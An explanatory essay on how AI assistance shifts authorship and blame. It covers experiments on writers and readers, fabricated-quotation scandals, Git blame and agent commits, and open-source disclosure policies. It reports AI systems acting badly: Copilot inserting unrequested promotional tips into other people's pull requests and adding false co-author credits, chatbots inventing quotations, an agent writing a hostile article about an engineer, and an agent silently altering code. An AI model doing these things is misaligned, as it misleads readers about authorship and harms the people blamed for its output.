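Afterwards, participants rated how willing they would be to take responsibility if someone criticised their text for deceptive content, plagiarism, invading privacy or bias. Essay writers who had started from ChatGPT's draft were significantly less willing than those who wrote alone to take responsibility for deception, privacy and bias, but not for plagiarism. Among story writers, the drop was significant only for deception. Polishing alone made no significant difference to any of the four.

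The participants chose how to write, so those who accepted a draft may already have cared less about their text. The researchers adjusted for pay, writing confidence and familiarity with ChatGPT, but couldn't adjust for how much people cared. The criticism was also imaginary. Still, the difference between having AI write a draft and having it polish one makes sense, since people probably feel less need to defend a claim they didn't come up with.

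Writers who feel less responsible for a text are still fully responsible for it. These participants had final control over everything they submitted. Other people also tend to blame AI users for a bad text about as much as they blame those who wrote unaided, so writers who expect to be excused because they used ChatGPT may be wrong.

More recent research tracks how the feeling of authorship changes as people write. For *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 native English speakers to write an essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the chatbot, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone and how much they trusted the chatbot to help.

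On average, confidence fell by 0.115 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.111. Over the four or five exchanges a typical participant had, each change amounts to about half a point. The average combines very different groups. Confidence stayed roughly level for 57% of participants, ended at least two points lower for 27%, and fell by at least two points and then recovered for another 11%. All three groups started about equally confident.

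Participants whose confidence fell asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady. They felt less like the author and less in control, and their essays contained more of the chatbot's wording and ideas. Those who regained confidence asked for feedback more often than those who didn't.

Park and colleagues only observed what people chose to do, so their study can't establish that asking for feedback instead of edits protects a writer's sense of authorship. Handing over the editing may lower confidence, or people who are already struggling may be more likely to hand it over. Having to rate themselves before every request could also have affected participants, 19% of whom described the ratings as distracting or as making them more mindful of their choices.

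Just after finishing, these writers had a fairly accurate sense of their own part, at least as groups, since those who had used more of the chatbot's text also felt less like the author. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, by contrast, participants asked a week later often mistook a chatbot's idea for their own. The two experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that writers who may later have to explain who wrote what should record it the same day.

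### How much authorship readers credit to the writer

Li, Liang and colleagues also studied readers in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024). They collected 407 essays and stories from people who had written alone, with ChatGPT's editing or from ChatGPT's draft, then asked 786 other people to judge six texts each. They told about half of these readers how the writer had used ChatGPT, and showed each of them texts written in only one of the three ways. They told the other half nothing about ChatGPT's use and showed them a random mixture.

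At the end, readers rated their agreement with four statements: that the writers were responsible for the articles, had created them, deserved credit for them, and had produced them through their efforts. Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the drafts credited the writers with significantly less authorship than every other group did. Readers who knew ChatGPT had only edited the texts also credited the writers with less authorship than did readers who knew the writers had worked alone, but this difference was smaller.

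The readers who were told nothing about ChatGPT's drafts are the most useful comparison for ordinary documents, which often come without disclosure. About 35% of the collected texts had started as ChatGPT's drafts, but these readers credited the writers with more authorship than readers who knew about the drafts. People evidently assume that the human did most of the work when they see a byline with no explanation.

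The effect of disclosure on blame is less clear. Only one of the four statements mentions responsibility, and Li and colleagues report a single score for authorship, so readers could have given the writer less credit while holding them just as responsible. That is roughly what happened to the blogger Robin in Earp and colleagues' experiment. The texts also had no planted fault. Disclosure lowered readers' opinion of the AI-drafted texts as well, so a writer who discloses AI use might lose credit without gaining protection from criticism.

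### Readers get the writer wrong

AI can also change what readers think of the writer as a person. The largest study of this is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

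Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Just over half of those who preferred it said one reason was that it expressed their opinion better than they had.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs, without being told about any AI use, and rated the texts and writers on 29 characteristics. The table shows how some of these ratings changed when AI had helped, and how acceptable the writers said they would find each kind of change. Both use scales of 0 to 100.

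| Impression on readers | Change with AI | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political views | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident, more optimistic and less angry. Readers were more likely to think the writers had higher incomes, had more education and spoke English as their first language. The changes were largest for people whose own writing made the weakest impression. Writers who had sounded unsure of themselves gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded sure gained fewer than 3.

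A shift of 4.5 points won't make a moderate opinion extreme. The shift was larger when the AI worked from a list of reasons, at 7.4 points in a later experiment, and smaller when it rewrote a full paragraph. But it matters for blame because readers who dislike an opinion will blame the person who signed it, and part of what they dislike may be firmness the AI added. These writers were involved and could have changed the text, so the blame isn't fully misplaced, though it still rests on a mistaken picture of what they believe.

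The researchers showed another 669 writers notices before they edited, some of which included a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited or on which version they preferred. The writers may have noticed the change and accepted it in exchange for a better paragraph, or they may have seen nothing wrong with the paragraph even after reading the notice. To notice that a paragraph sounds slightly too certain, writers need to remember well how certain they were, whereas they can catch an invented fact by searching.

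Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either, but a more elaborate method did. The researchers had the AI write several versions, used a model trained on readers' ratings to predict how extreme each would seem, and picked the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The method also reduced the clarity and confidence that writers had liked in the AI's versions. Companies that want people to use their writing tools therefore have a reason not to fix the problem.

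The distortion also benefits the writer. In a further experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They entrusted 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph, and the advantage was greatest where the AI had changed readers' impressions the most. Röttger and colleagues didn't test what happens when such a paragraph turns out to be false. Readers might forgive a writer they trust, or might be harsher on someone who sounded well informed.

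The study covered UK political opinion with little at stake, and the models date from 2025. A politician whose career depends on a paragraph would presumably read it more closely than a paid volunteer did. Readers also didn't know that AI was involved, and knowing might have changed their impressions, though readers of most documents don't know this either.

### When a colleague used the AI

A writer working alone can look back at what they asked a chatbot to do, but a co-author sees only what a colleague sends. If AI help makes strangers seem clearer and better informed, it may do the same for colleagues, and their co-authors may then check the work less carefully than they should.

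Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, call the wider problem "contribution dissolution". They argue that in ordinary teamwork, people know who contributed what because they heard their colleagues propose ideas and defend them against objections. When an AI agent summarises a meeting, reconciles two people's drafts or tidies up shared notes, nobody sees those contributions take shape in the same way. Tidying up can quietly restructure an argument and move the credit for its main idea from one person to another. A colleague may have prompted, reviewed and accepted a passage and still be unable to defend it.

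Most proposed remedies, such as statements about AI use or logs of every exchange with an agent, rest on the assumption that the information exists and only needs to be recorded. Imteyaz and colleagues doubt this in their workshop proposal, *Nobody Did This*. In one planned exercise, groups get a finished report, its drafts and a complete log, and have to work out who had the central idea, whose view won a disagreement, whose contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should answer for the main claim if it is wrong. The organisers expect the log to give no definitive answers.

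The organisers are probably right about the central idea, since someone may have had it in a corridor. But they wrote both the materials and the prediction, and the proposal has no data. Who should answer for a false claim also seems easier to settle than the other questions, because it depends on who agreed to check the claim rather than where it came from. A team can write that person's name down in one line before starting work. The organisers accept that documentation works well where human and AI contributions stay separate, as in a grammar check. Their own acknowledgements show how blurred that line can be. They claim full authorship and made the thematic decisions without AI, but they used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure".

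Teams can also shift blame onto the AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. That might keep an innocent colleague from being blamed, but it also excuses whoever should have checked the work.

When one member of a team uses AI badly, it can affect the others. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article with two bylines because it contained invented quotations. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then wrote a hostile article about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, one of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, publicly accepted responsibility for the quotations. He said he had been ill and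 rushing, and had accidentally quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog as Shambaugh's own words. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site dismissed Edwards. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for the story, although he had not produced the quotations.

Until Edwards spoke up, readers couldn't tell which of the two named authors was responsible. His statement probably did more for his co-author than any label could have, but it depended on his being willing to make it and remembering correctly what he had done. Fisher apologized as editor-in-chief, and answering for the publication is part of that job, so his apology doesn't mean that readers blamed him personally.

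Courts have punished people for AI text that a colleague produced. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), three lawyers signed a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. One had used his firm's AI tool to find the cases, and the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the lawsuit. The other two had let their signatures go on the filing without reading it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm prepared an outline with AI and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing where it had come from. A retired judge overseeing part of the case ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 between them but did not penalise any individual lawyer.

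These lawyers took blame for AI text they hadn't produced, but the blame wasn't misplaced. US court rules make lawyers who sign a filing responsible for checking it, and looking up nine cases doesn't take long. It is harder to find a case outside legal practice in which a co-author with no such duty took the blame for a colleague's AI text. Colleagues may settle most such disputes in private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that the disputes are rare.

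### People quoted in someone else's text

When a document mixes AI output and human work, the people most clearly uninvolved in writing it are often those it quotes or cites. Shambaugh had not spoken to Ars Technica, yet a reader who disliked the words attributed to him would have blamed him for them, and a co-author's byline would not have prevented that.

The same can happen to scholars. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how Sarah S. Richardson learned from the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* that an AI-invented citation involved her work. The title suggests that the editor did more than duty required, and someone in Richardson's position would normally have little chance of finding out. A false citation can make scholars appear to support a claim they reject, and later authors may copy it. It may still do less harm than a false quotation, because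 most readers skip the references.

### Invented quotations in and around books

Two sets of reports from October 2026 show that much depends on who brought in the AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Steven Rosenbaum gives his own account of a scandal that broke in May. His book about AI and truth had been out for five days when a New York Times reporter rang to ask about the source of a quotation. Two days later, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. Rosenbaum later found that 26 quotations were faulty.

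Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He insists he wrote the book himself. He says that during 15 months of editing, AI "fixed" some quotations by rewording them. The book attributed one of them to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. The more obvious errors, such as links that led nowhere, were easy to catch, but the plausible ones got through.

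The book went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Tracked changes show what an editor altered in a manuscript, but not whether a quotation was accurate when it entered the manuscript. The disclosure didn't help readers much either, because it covered the whole book and didn't identify which quotations to doubt.

Rosenbaum accepts the blame, saying, "I should have caught them." He is right, since he chose the tools and could have compared each quotation with its source. He also asks whether AI companies prefer charming answers to true ones, which is a reasonable criticism, but he still had a duty to check. He is also defending his own conduct while he has a book to sell, and outsiders can't tell from his account exactly how each of the 26 quotations went wrong. His editors' responsibility is less clear. Rosenbaum says they challenged citations, but book publishers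 generally leave fact-checking to authors.

The other reports concern authors who hadn't used AI themselves. Pearl (2026), in *As They Supposedly Battle AI Slop, Major Publishers Reportedly Cover Their Books*, summarises a Wired investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous people in publishing. Three of the five largest publishers were allegedly using AI for publicity material, cover text or cover art without telling the authors. Later that month, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, Wired reported that one bestselling author had found invented quotations from their novel in the publisher's marketing copy, and that the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained.

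The false quotations were in the advertising, not in the novel. The case looks more like the poll beside the Guardian's report than like Rosenbaum's book, because the author's work was sound and somebody else put AI output next to it. Readers who bought the novel for a line that wasn't in it could easily blame the novelist, whose name would be on the cover and probably in the advertisement. Other authors told Wired about suggested revisions that didn't entirely make sense. Those are riskier in one way, since accepted revisions become part of the book, but an author can normally reject them.

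The evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous author, and there is no report of a reader blaming that author. Macmillan, one of the five publishers, told Wired that its leadership had not directed staff to use Google's Gemini for any part of the publishing process. Pearl says from experience that publishers often put little effort into such copy before AI existed, so authors have long had to live with bad descriptions of their books. A tired human copywriter might praise a novel in clichés, but is much less likely to invent quotations.

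### Should the person who signs answer for everything?

According to a traditional view, whoever signs a text is responsible for all of it. When a document mixes AI and human writing, this spares readers from working out who wrote which clause and stops signers from shifting blame to a chatbot or a colleague. It also gives everyone who signs a reason to read the text first. The two lawyers in *Wadsworth* would have caught the problem if they had taken their signatures seriously, and a rule that excused them for not checking would give signers less reason to check.

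The rule is harsh on people who sign things they can't realistically check. A statistician who joins a paper with 30 authors can vouch for the statistics but not for the translations of medieval sources. If a historian on the team used AI to invent a translation, blaming the statistician protects no one and makes the statistician a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for the team.

On the opposing view, duty should follow control, so people should answer for what they could have prevented. This is closer to how the path model describes ordinary blame, and it handles the statistician's case well. But control is hard to prove when a text doesn't show who wrote which part. Every member of a team can say that somebody else handled that paragraph, and some may sincerely misremember. This view also tempts people to avoid control, for example by never opening the draft.

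Separating the duty to answer to readers from blame makes the two views easier to reconcile. Everyone who signs can owe readers a correction and an honest account of what happened, whoever caused the error. The blame each person deserves should depend on what they had agreed to check, what their role required and what they could have found with reasonable effort. The judge in *Wadsworth* did something like this by punishing all three lawyers but fining the one who had used AI three times as much as each of the others.

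How much checking a co-author can reasonably be expected to do depends on the kind of fault. Anyone with the source can check a quotation, so a co-author has a weak excuse for missing 26 false ones, but a better excuse for missing a false quotation from an interview that only a colleague attended. A co-author can't look up how strongly a colleague meant an opinion to sound, so only the colleague can tell when the text has overstated it.

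Neither view blames the novelist whose publisher invented the quotations, provided the novelist didn't approve the copy. The novelist didn't sign the advertisement and had no control over it. Many other cases will depend on what people agreed beforehand. A co-author who wants to know which passages came from a chatbot needs to ask while the colleague still remembers.

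## What happens in code, where every change has a recorded author?

Most software projects keep their files in Git, a version-control system that stores every saved change with a name and a date. A programmer can look up who last changed a line, which no reader of a co-written report can do. But the recorded name is that of the account that saved the change, and an AI agent can work under a person's account.

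### How Git records authors

A commit is a saved set of changes to files, with a message describing them. Its author field records who wrote the change, and its committer field records who added it to the project's history. The two differ when, for example, a volunteer emails in a correction and a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) adds it. Git normally takes these names from settings on the computer and doesn't check them.

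Git's author field holds one author. People who wrote a change together can end the commit message with a line such as "Co-authored-by: Ana", followed by an email address. Git treats this line as ordinary text, but GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, displays the co-authors alongside the author.

A pull request is a proposal to add commits to a project. It has a description and a discussion, and other programmers usually review it before a maintainer accepts it. GitHub stores the description on its own site, outside the Git history.

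The command `git blame` shows the last commit to change each line of a file, with its author and date. Programmers mostly use it to find someone who can explain the code, but researchers also use it to trace bugs. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a method called SZZ, which runs `git blame` on the lines changed in a bug fix to find the commit that introduced the bug. Despite the command's name, the last person to change a line may have had nothing to do with the fault in it.

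### Ana's function and Ben's agent

In an invented example, Ana writes a 40-line function that works out delivery charges for an online shop. Line 22 gives free delivery on orders of £100 or more:

`if total >= 100:`

A month later Ben asks an AI agent to tidy the file. The agent runs on Ben's computer, under his account. It replaces the tabs at the start of each line with spaces, which changes every line except the first, which isn't indented. It also changes line 22 to `if total > 100:`, so a customer who spends exactly £100 now pays for delivery. The agent then commits everything in Ben's name.

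The table shows whom `git blame` names afterwards. The last two columns use options that ignore changes in spacing or skip a chosen commit.

| Line | What the agent changed | Ordinary `git blame` | Ignoring spacing | Skipping Ben's commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 22 | Spacing, and the bug | Ben | Ben | Ana |
| The other 38 | Spacing only | Ben | Ana | Ana |

Ordinary `git blame` leads to the commit that caused the bug. It is fair to hold Ben responsible, since he ordered the tidying and could have checked the result. If he had hidden the changes in spacing, he would have seen only line 22 instead of all 39 changed lines. But the command also names Ben for the other 38 lines, which Ana wrote. If one of them had contained a mistake from the beginning, a colleague might blame Ben for it, although neither he nor the agent had caused it.

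Skipping the commit creates the opposite problem. Many projects keep a list of commits that only reformatted code and have `git blame` skip them, so that tidying doesn't hide the original authors' names. If someone adds Ben's commit to the list, Git traces line 22 back to Ana and puts her name beside a bug she had no part in. Having `git blame` ignore spacing can also blame the wrong person. Indentation affects what a Python program does, so if the agent had broken the function by changing only a line's indentation, this option would also have named Ana.

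The agent doesn't appear in the table. If the commit message had ended with "Co-authored-by: Claude", ordinary `git blame` would still have shown Ben's name, and a colleague would have had to open the commit to find Claude's. The co-author line would also have covered all 39 changed lines, so the commit would have looked the same if Ben had made the mistake on line 22 himself and the agent had only changed the spacing.

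### When the record names only a person

Agents commit code under people's names on a large scale. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) includes an audit of a mathematical project in which language models wrote all the code. Of its 2,778 commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and another 324 came from people's accounts but listed an agent as co-author. The remaining 1,990, or 72%, carried no sign of AI. Early in the project, the agents ran on developers' computers, and Git automatically recorded their commits under whatever name was in its settings. The auditors could see the error only because they already knew that AI had written all the code, which outsiders usually can't know about a project.

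*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of faults in AI-generated code, had to identify AI commits by the account, the author's name, the author's email address or a co-author line. If a tool left none of these traces, the study counted its work as a person's.

Whether a commit credits AI seems to depend heavily on the tool. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools. In 31%, the commit clearly credited AI with generating or assisting the work, while 68% only mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support". The choice of tool predicted explicit credit better than any other factor in the analysis. Some tools add a credit automatically, so a credit may reflect a default setting more than the AI's contribution or the programmer's honesty.

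Code reviewers therefore have to guess. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they rarely see exactly which lines AI wrote, so they infer it from things like the description, the tests and the contributor's behavior. Programmers in the research for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) even had trouble separating AI-generated code from their own with existing tools.

### Copilot's tips in people's pull requests

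Two incidents in the spring of 2026 involved Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft and GitHub offer to programmers. In the first, a colleague of Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, asked Copilot to fix a typo in one of Manson's pull requests. Copilot fixed it and added a sentence to the pull request's description, inviting readers to start Copilot tasks "from anywhere on your macOS or Windows machine with Raycast". Raycast is another company's productivity app. Manson published a screenshot on 30 March, as Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports.

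According to TechSpot, Manson told The Register that he hadn't known Copilot could edit other users' descriptions and couldn't think of a valid use for that ability. His colleague had asked only for help with a typo, so neither of them had any part in the advertising tip, but it appeared in text Manson had written.

The press reported two figures for the number of affected pull requests, and heise's *Advertisement or tip?* gives both. The lower figure, about 11,000, is for pull requests containing the Raycast sentence, and the higher, about 1.5 million, is for those containing a hidden marker, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". Copilot placed this marker before tips of all kinds, including ones about Slack and Microsoft Teams.

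Neither figure counts people whose own text Copilot had altered. In pavo-etc's *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter said that the 1.5 million were pull requests Copilot had created. Programmers who let Copilot write an entire pull request can expect it to write the description too. The 11,000 may also include many such pull requests. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* describes all 1.5 million as "affected". They did all contain the tips, but if the commenter is right, the description greatly overstates how many people were in Manson's position.

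GitHub disabled the tips within about a day, but its explanations were not fully consistent. Tim Rogers, a product manager for Copilot, wrote that the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent and that including them had been "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, posted that the tips had been acceptable in Copilot's own pull requests but became "icky" once people could summon Copilot to work on any pull request. In a statement to Windows Central, Woodward blamed a "programming logic issue" that had put a tip in the wrong place, and said that GitHub had no plans to include advertisements. Microsoft also told Windows Latest (2026) that it was a bug.

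These accounts are compatible if GitHub deliberately added tips to Copilot's own pull requests but didn't consider what would happen when Copilot edited someone else's. Calling that a "bug" is generous, because the tips themselves worked as designed. GitHub put them in other people's text without asking, which matters more here than whether they were advertisements.

Raycast, not Manson, got most of the misplaced suspicion. In the Hacker News discussion, several people guessed that Raycast had inserted the sentence. One wrote that blaming Copilot or GitHub was unjustified, then followed the link in the tip to GitHub's own documentation and corrected the comment. A Raycast employee wrote, "we didn't know about it, learnt about it here". The employee had an interest in saying so, but the hidden marker also points to Copilot.

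This is a small but well-documented case of misattribution. Programmers who knew the platform suspected an apparently uninvolved company because its name was in the text and it seemed to benefit. They could correct the mistake because the marker was visible in the description's source and somebody looked there. Readers of a news page seldom have such evidence or the skill to find it.

### Copilot credited for work it had no part in

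The second incident affected the Git record itself. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), gained a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`. It could add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits involving AI, but was off by default. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Courtney Webster, a Microsoft product manager, then proposed changing the default from "off" to "all". Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the VS Code team, approved and merged the change on 16 April, without a release note.

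The "all" option covered any use of AI, even accepting a suggestion for the end of a line. A narrower option, "chatAndAgent", was supposed to limit the credit to help from a chatbot or an agent. When heise's *WTF* tested version 1.118, it found the narrower option switched on by default, so the default may have varied by version.

The new default exaggerated Copilot's part by calling it a co-author when it had only completed a line. Developers also found the credit on commits for which they hadn't used Copilot, even after switching off VS Code's AI features. VS Code added the credit after they had finished the commit message, so they couldn't see and delete it before committing. One developer threw away a message that Copilot had suggested, wrote another by hand and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

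Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough checking, and denied any "ill intent by evil corporation". He said that some customers expected such a feature and that similar tools did the same. He also agreed that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI", according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. Microsoft's fix, planned for version 1.119, turned the setting off by default again and corrected the faulty detection. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that some users suspected Microsoft had wanted to inflate Copilot's usage figures, but it cites no evidence.

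Blame for the change itself was easy to place. GitHub's record showed that Webster had proposed it and Vasyura had approved it, both from their own accounts. Vasyura apologized publicly, and The Decoder calls him the developer behind the change. He hadn't proposed it, but his approval put the new default into the product.

Developers worried about their jobs because some employers allow only certain AI tools, or none. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes one who wrote, "Now I could look like I use a not-company-approved AI." A manager who found the line would have written evidence, apparently from the developer, of a breach that never happened. Blaming the developer would be misplaced because, although developers could in principle have prevented the credit by changing the setting, few people would look for a setting whose default had changed without notice. The Decoder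 also mentions concern about copyright, which may depend on how much of a work a person created.

A false AI credit can harm a programmer's reputation even where no rule forbids AI. In the earlier discussion about Copilot's tips, one participant wrote that seeing Claude credited on most of a project's commits was enough to "quickly dismiss the entire project as slop", a common insult for careless AI output. Such a reader would presumably dismiss hand-written work just as quickly if it carried a false Copilot credit. Another participant said a version of Copilot kept replacing the user's name in the author field with its own.

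Correcting a published commit is awkward because Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including its message and the previous commit's identifier. Removing a false credit from the message therefore changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one. Some organisations have still considered it. For example, 3GPP, a group that sets standards for mobile networks, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to replace a message that falsely credited Copilot.

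The press coverage doesn't identify anyone who was disciplined or dismissed because of the credit, and it lasted only a few weeks. A developer accused later could point to Microsoft's admission, which would help explain one suspicious line but wouldn't prove that the developer hadn't used Copilot.

### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects publish their code and often accept changes from strangers, so they have had to decide what contributors must disclose. The largest survey of their rules comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, who classified 281 policies, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% allowed AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. Nearly half (48.8%) required disclosure, 4.6% explicitly made it optional, and the rest gave no guidance on it.

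The projects that do want disclosure disagree about its form. The table shows some of the rules that Hora and colleagues quote.

| Project | Rule on marking AI help |
|---|---|
| Apache Kafka | A line such as "Co-Authored-By" or "Generated-by" in the commit message |
| Nextcloud | A declaration in the pull request, plus "Assisted-by" in each commit with AI content |
| RustPython | The tool and the extent of its help in both places, using "Assisted-by" and not "Co-authored-by" |
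| Requests | No AI co-author lines, and the contributor takes ownership of every line |
| Python | Disclosure is welcome but optional |
| Zig | No AI-generated code or prose |

The line that VS Code added would have been normal for Kafka, in the wrong form for RustPython and forbidden in Requests. In Zig, it would have looked like an admission that the contributor had broken the project's central rule. A contributor who followed one project's rules could unknowingly break another's.

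Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have debated their rule on AI-generated code in public. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy followed a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and came out with Linux 7.0. Its most important provision, set out in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, sign it off personally and take full responsibility for it.

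Linux kernel contributors mark AI help with a separate "Assisted-by" tag. The documentation for version 7.0 asked them to name the agent and model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed plain "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that product names gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information. The documentation now uses the shorter form.

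Some developers had wanted to drop the requirement. *Re: Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes one of them, Jeff Layton, complaining that not everybody followed it. In the same discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h), who looks after the kernel's stable releases, insisted on keeping some kind of tag, though he didn't care which model had helped. He wrote that a patch with AI help needs to be "evaluated differently than if it was made only by a person".

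Kroah-Hartman wants the "Assisted-by" tag to warn reviewers before they accept the code, not to divide blame after something breaks. This fits the kernel's rule on responsibility, which is the same whether AI wrote one line or all of them. "Assisted-by" also fits that rule better than "Co-authored-by", because a co-author sounds like someone who could answer questions about the work.

Of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 43.4% explicitly state that humans are responsible, and none exempts contributors from responsibility. The social network Mastodon goes furthest among their examples, making the human contributor "the sole party responsible". Mastodon's policy, like the rule that whoever signs a document is responsible for all of it, leaves out other people who approved the work, such as a maintainer who accepts a change after a careless review.

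Some penalties are severe enough to make false suspicion a concern. Maintainers of Deno, a platform for running programs, reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed AI use. Maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, keep a public list of people who submit bad AI contributions, and other projects may use the list to identify "bad actors". Someone wrongly put on such a list could lose the trust of projects that had never seen their code. Hora and colleagues studied what the policies contain, not how fairly maintainers apply them, so their survey doesn't show how often people are wrongly penalized.

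Almost none of these rules would have identified the faulty line in Ana's function. Of the 105 places where policies told contributors to put a disclosure, 68 were pull-request descriptions, 28 were commit messages, and only one was a comment in the code. The Godot game engine project defines "substantial code" in its AI policy and presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial, but an agent can introduce a bug in one line. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, suggested adding how an AI was used, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would tell reviewers more, but the tag would still apply to the whole commit.

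### Recording the AI's part line by line

Several tools now keep more detailed records than a co-author line. In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) compare four of them as of October 2026. Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line of code to the agent session that produced it and show a summary. PromptTrace links the line to a single instruction. Tracybot, their own tool, links it to both the instruction that produced the change and the planning conversation before it. A reviewer who finds a strange line can then see whether the developer asked for it.

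Tracybot takes a snapshot of the files just before an agent edits them and another just after, so the difference contains only the agent's work. When the developer commits the code, Tracybot links the snapshots to the commit with a Git note, a short text that Git stores separately. Adding the note leaves the commit's message and identifier unchanged, whereas removing a false co-author line changes both. If Ben had used Tracybot, the snapshots would have shown that the agent changed `>=` to `>`, and the conversation would have shown that he had asked only for tidying.

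The tool also has to assign an author to a line that a person edits after an agent. It compares the old and new versions of the changed block using a score called BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the block stays marked as the agent's, so that small changes such as formatting don't relabel AI code as human code. But a one-character change can leave two versions of a long block almost identical, so if Ben introduced a bug by hand into an agent's code, Tracybot could still attribute the faulty line to the agent.

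Albu and colleagues don't explain how the score would treat the opposite case, in which an agent reformats a function that a person wrote. Some participants in their survey found a choice between human and agent too crude for code both worked on, and asked for layers of authorship. A layered record could show that Ana wrote line 22, the agent changed its spacing and comparison sign, and Ben committed the result. It would also prevent Tracybot from hiding Ben's later mistakes.

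The evidence that Tracybot works is still thin. The 24 survey participants judged screenshots rather than using the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years' professional experience. In four of five scenarios, more than 83% agreed with how Tracybot had attributed the code. This shows that the attributions looked sensible to them, but not that the tool would help reviewers find the right person faster or blame the wrong one less often.

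Tracybot records only the agents connected to it. If a developer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, the tool treats it as human work. Some participants worried that companies would use the records to monitor their developers. If companies did, developers could avoid scrutiny by pasting code from a chatbot, and the record would name them as the author of the chatbot's mistakes.

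## Do labels and disclosures put blame in the right place?

Programmers can sometimes look up exactly what an AI agent did to a file, but readers of a news page get a few words at most, such as "Insights from AI" or "with AI assistance". A label or disclosure like this could change who readers think made the content, how much they trust it, and whom they blame for any problems with it, and each of these could change without the others.

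Nearly all the experiments on AI labels measure trust. Their results matter to a named person, who may lose readers' trust because of a label on somebody else's AI output. But distrust and blame can each occur without the other.

### Do readers notice who made what?

Researchers usually check that participants notice and understand a label, and exclude those who don't. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed people an email or a social media post from someone called JT. They told each participant that JT had written it alone, that JT had written it with AI help, or that an AI tool had written all of it. Then they asked who had written it and excluded anyone who answered wrongly. Of the 642 participants, 547 remained in the analysis. If most of the other 95 failed this question, about one in seven participants got the author wrong moments after being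 told.

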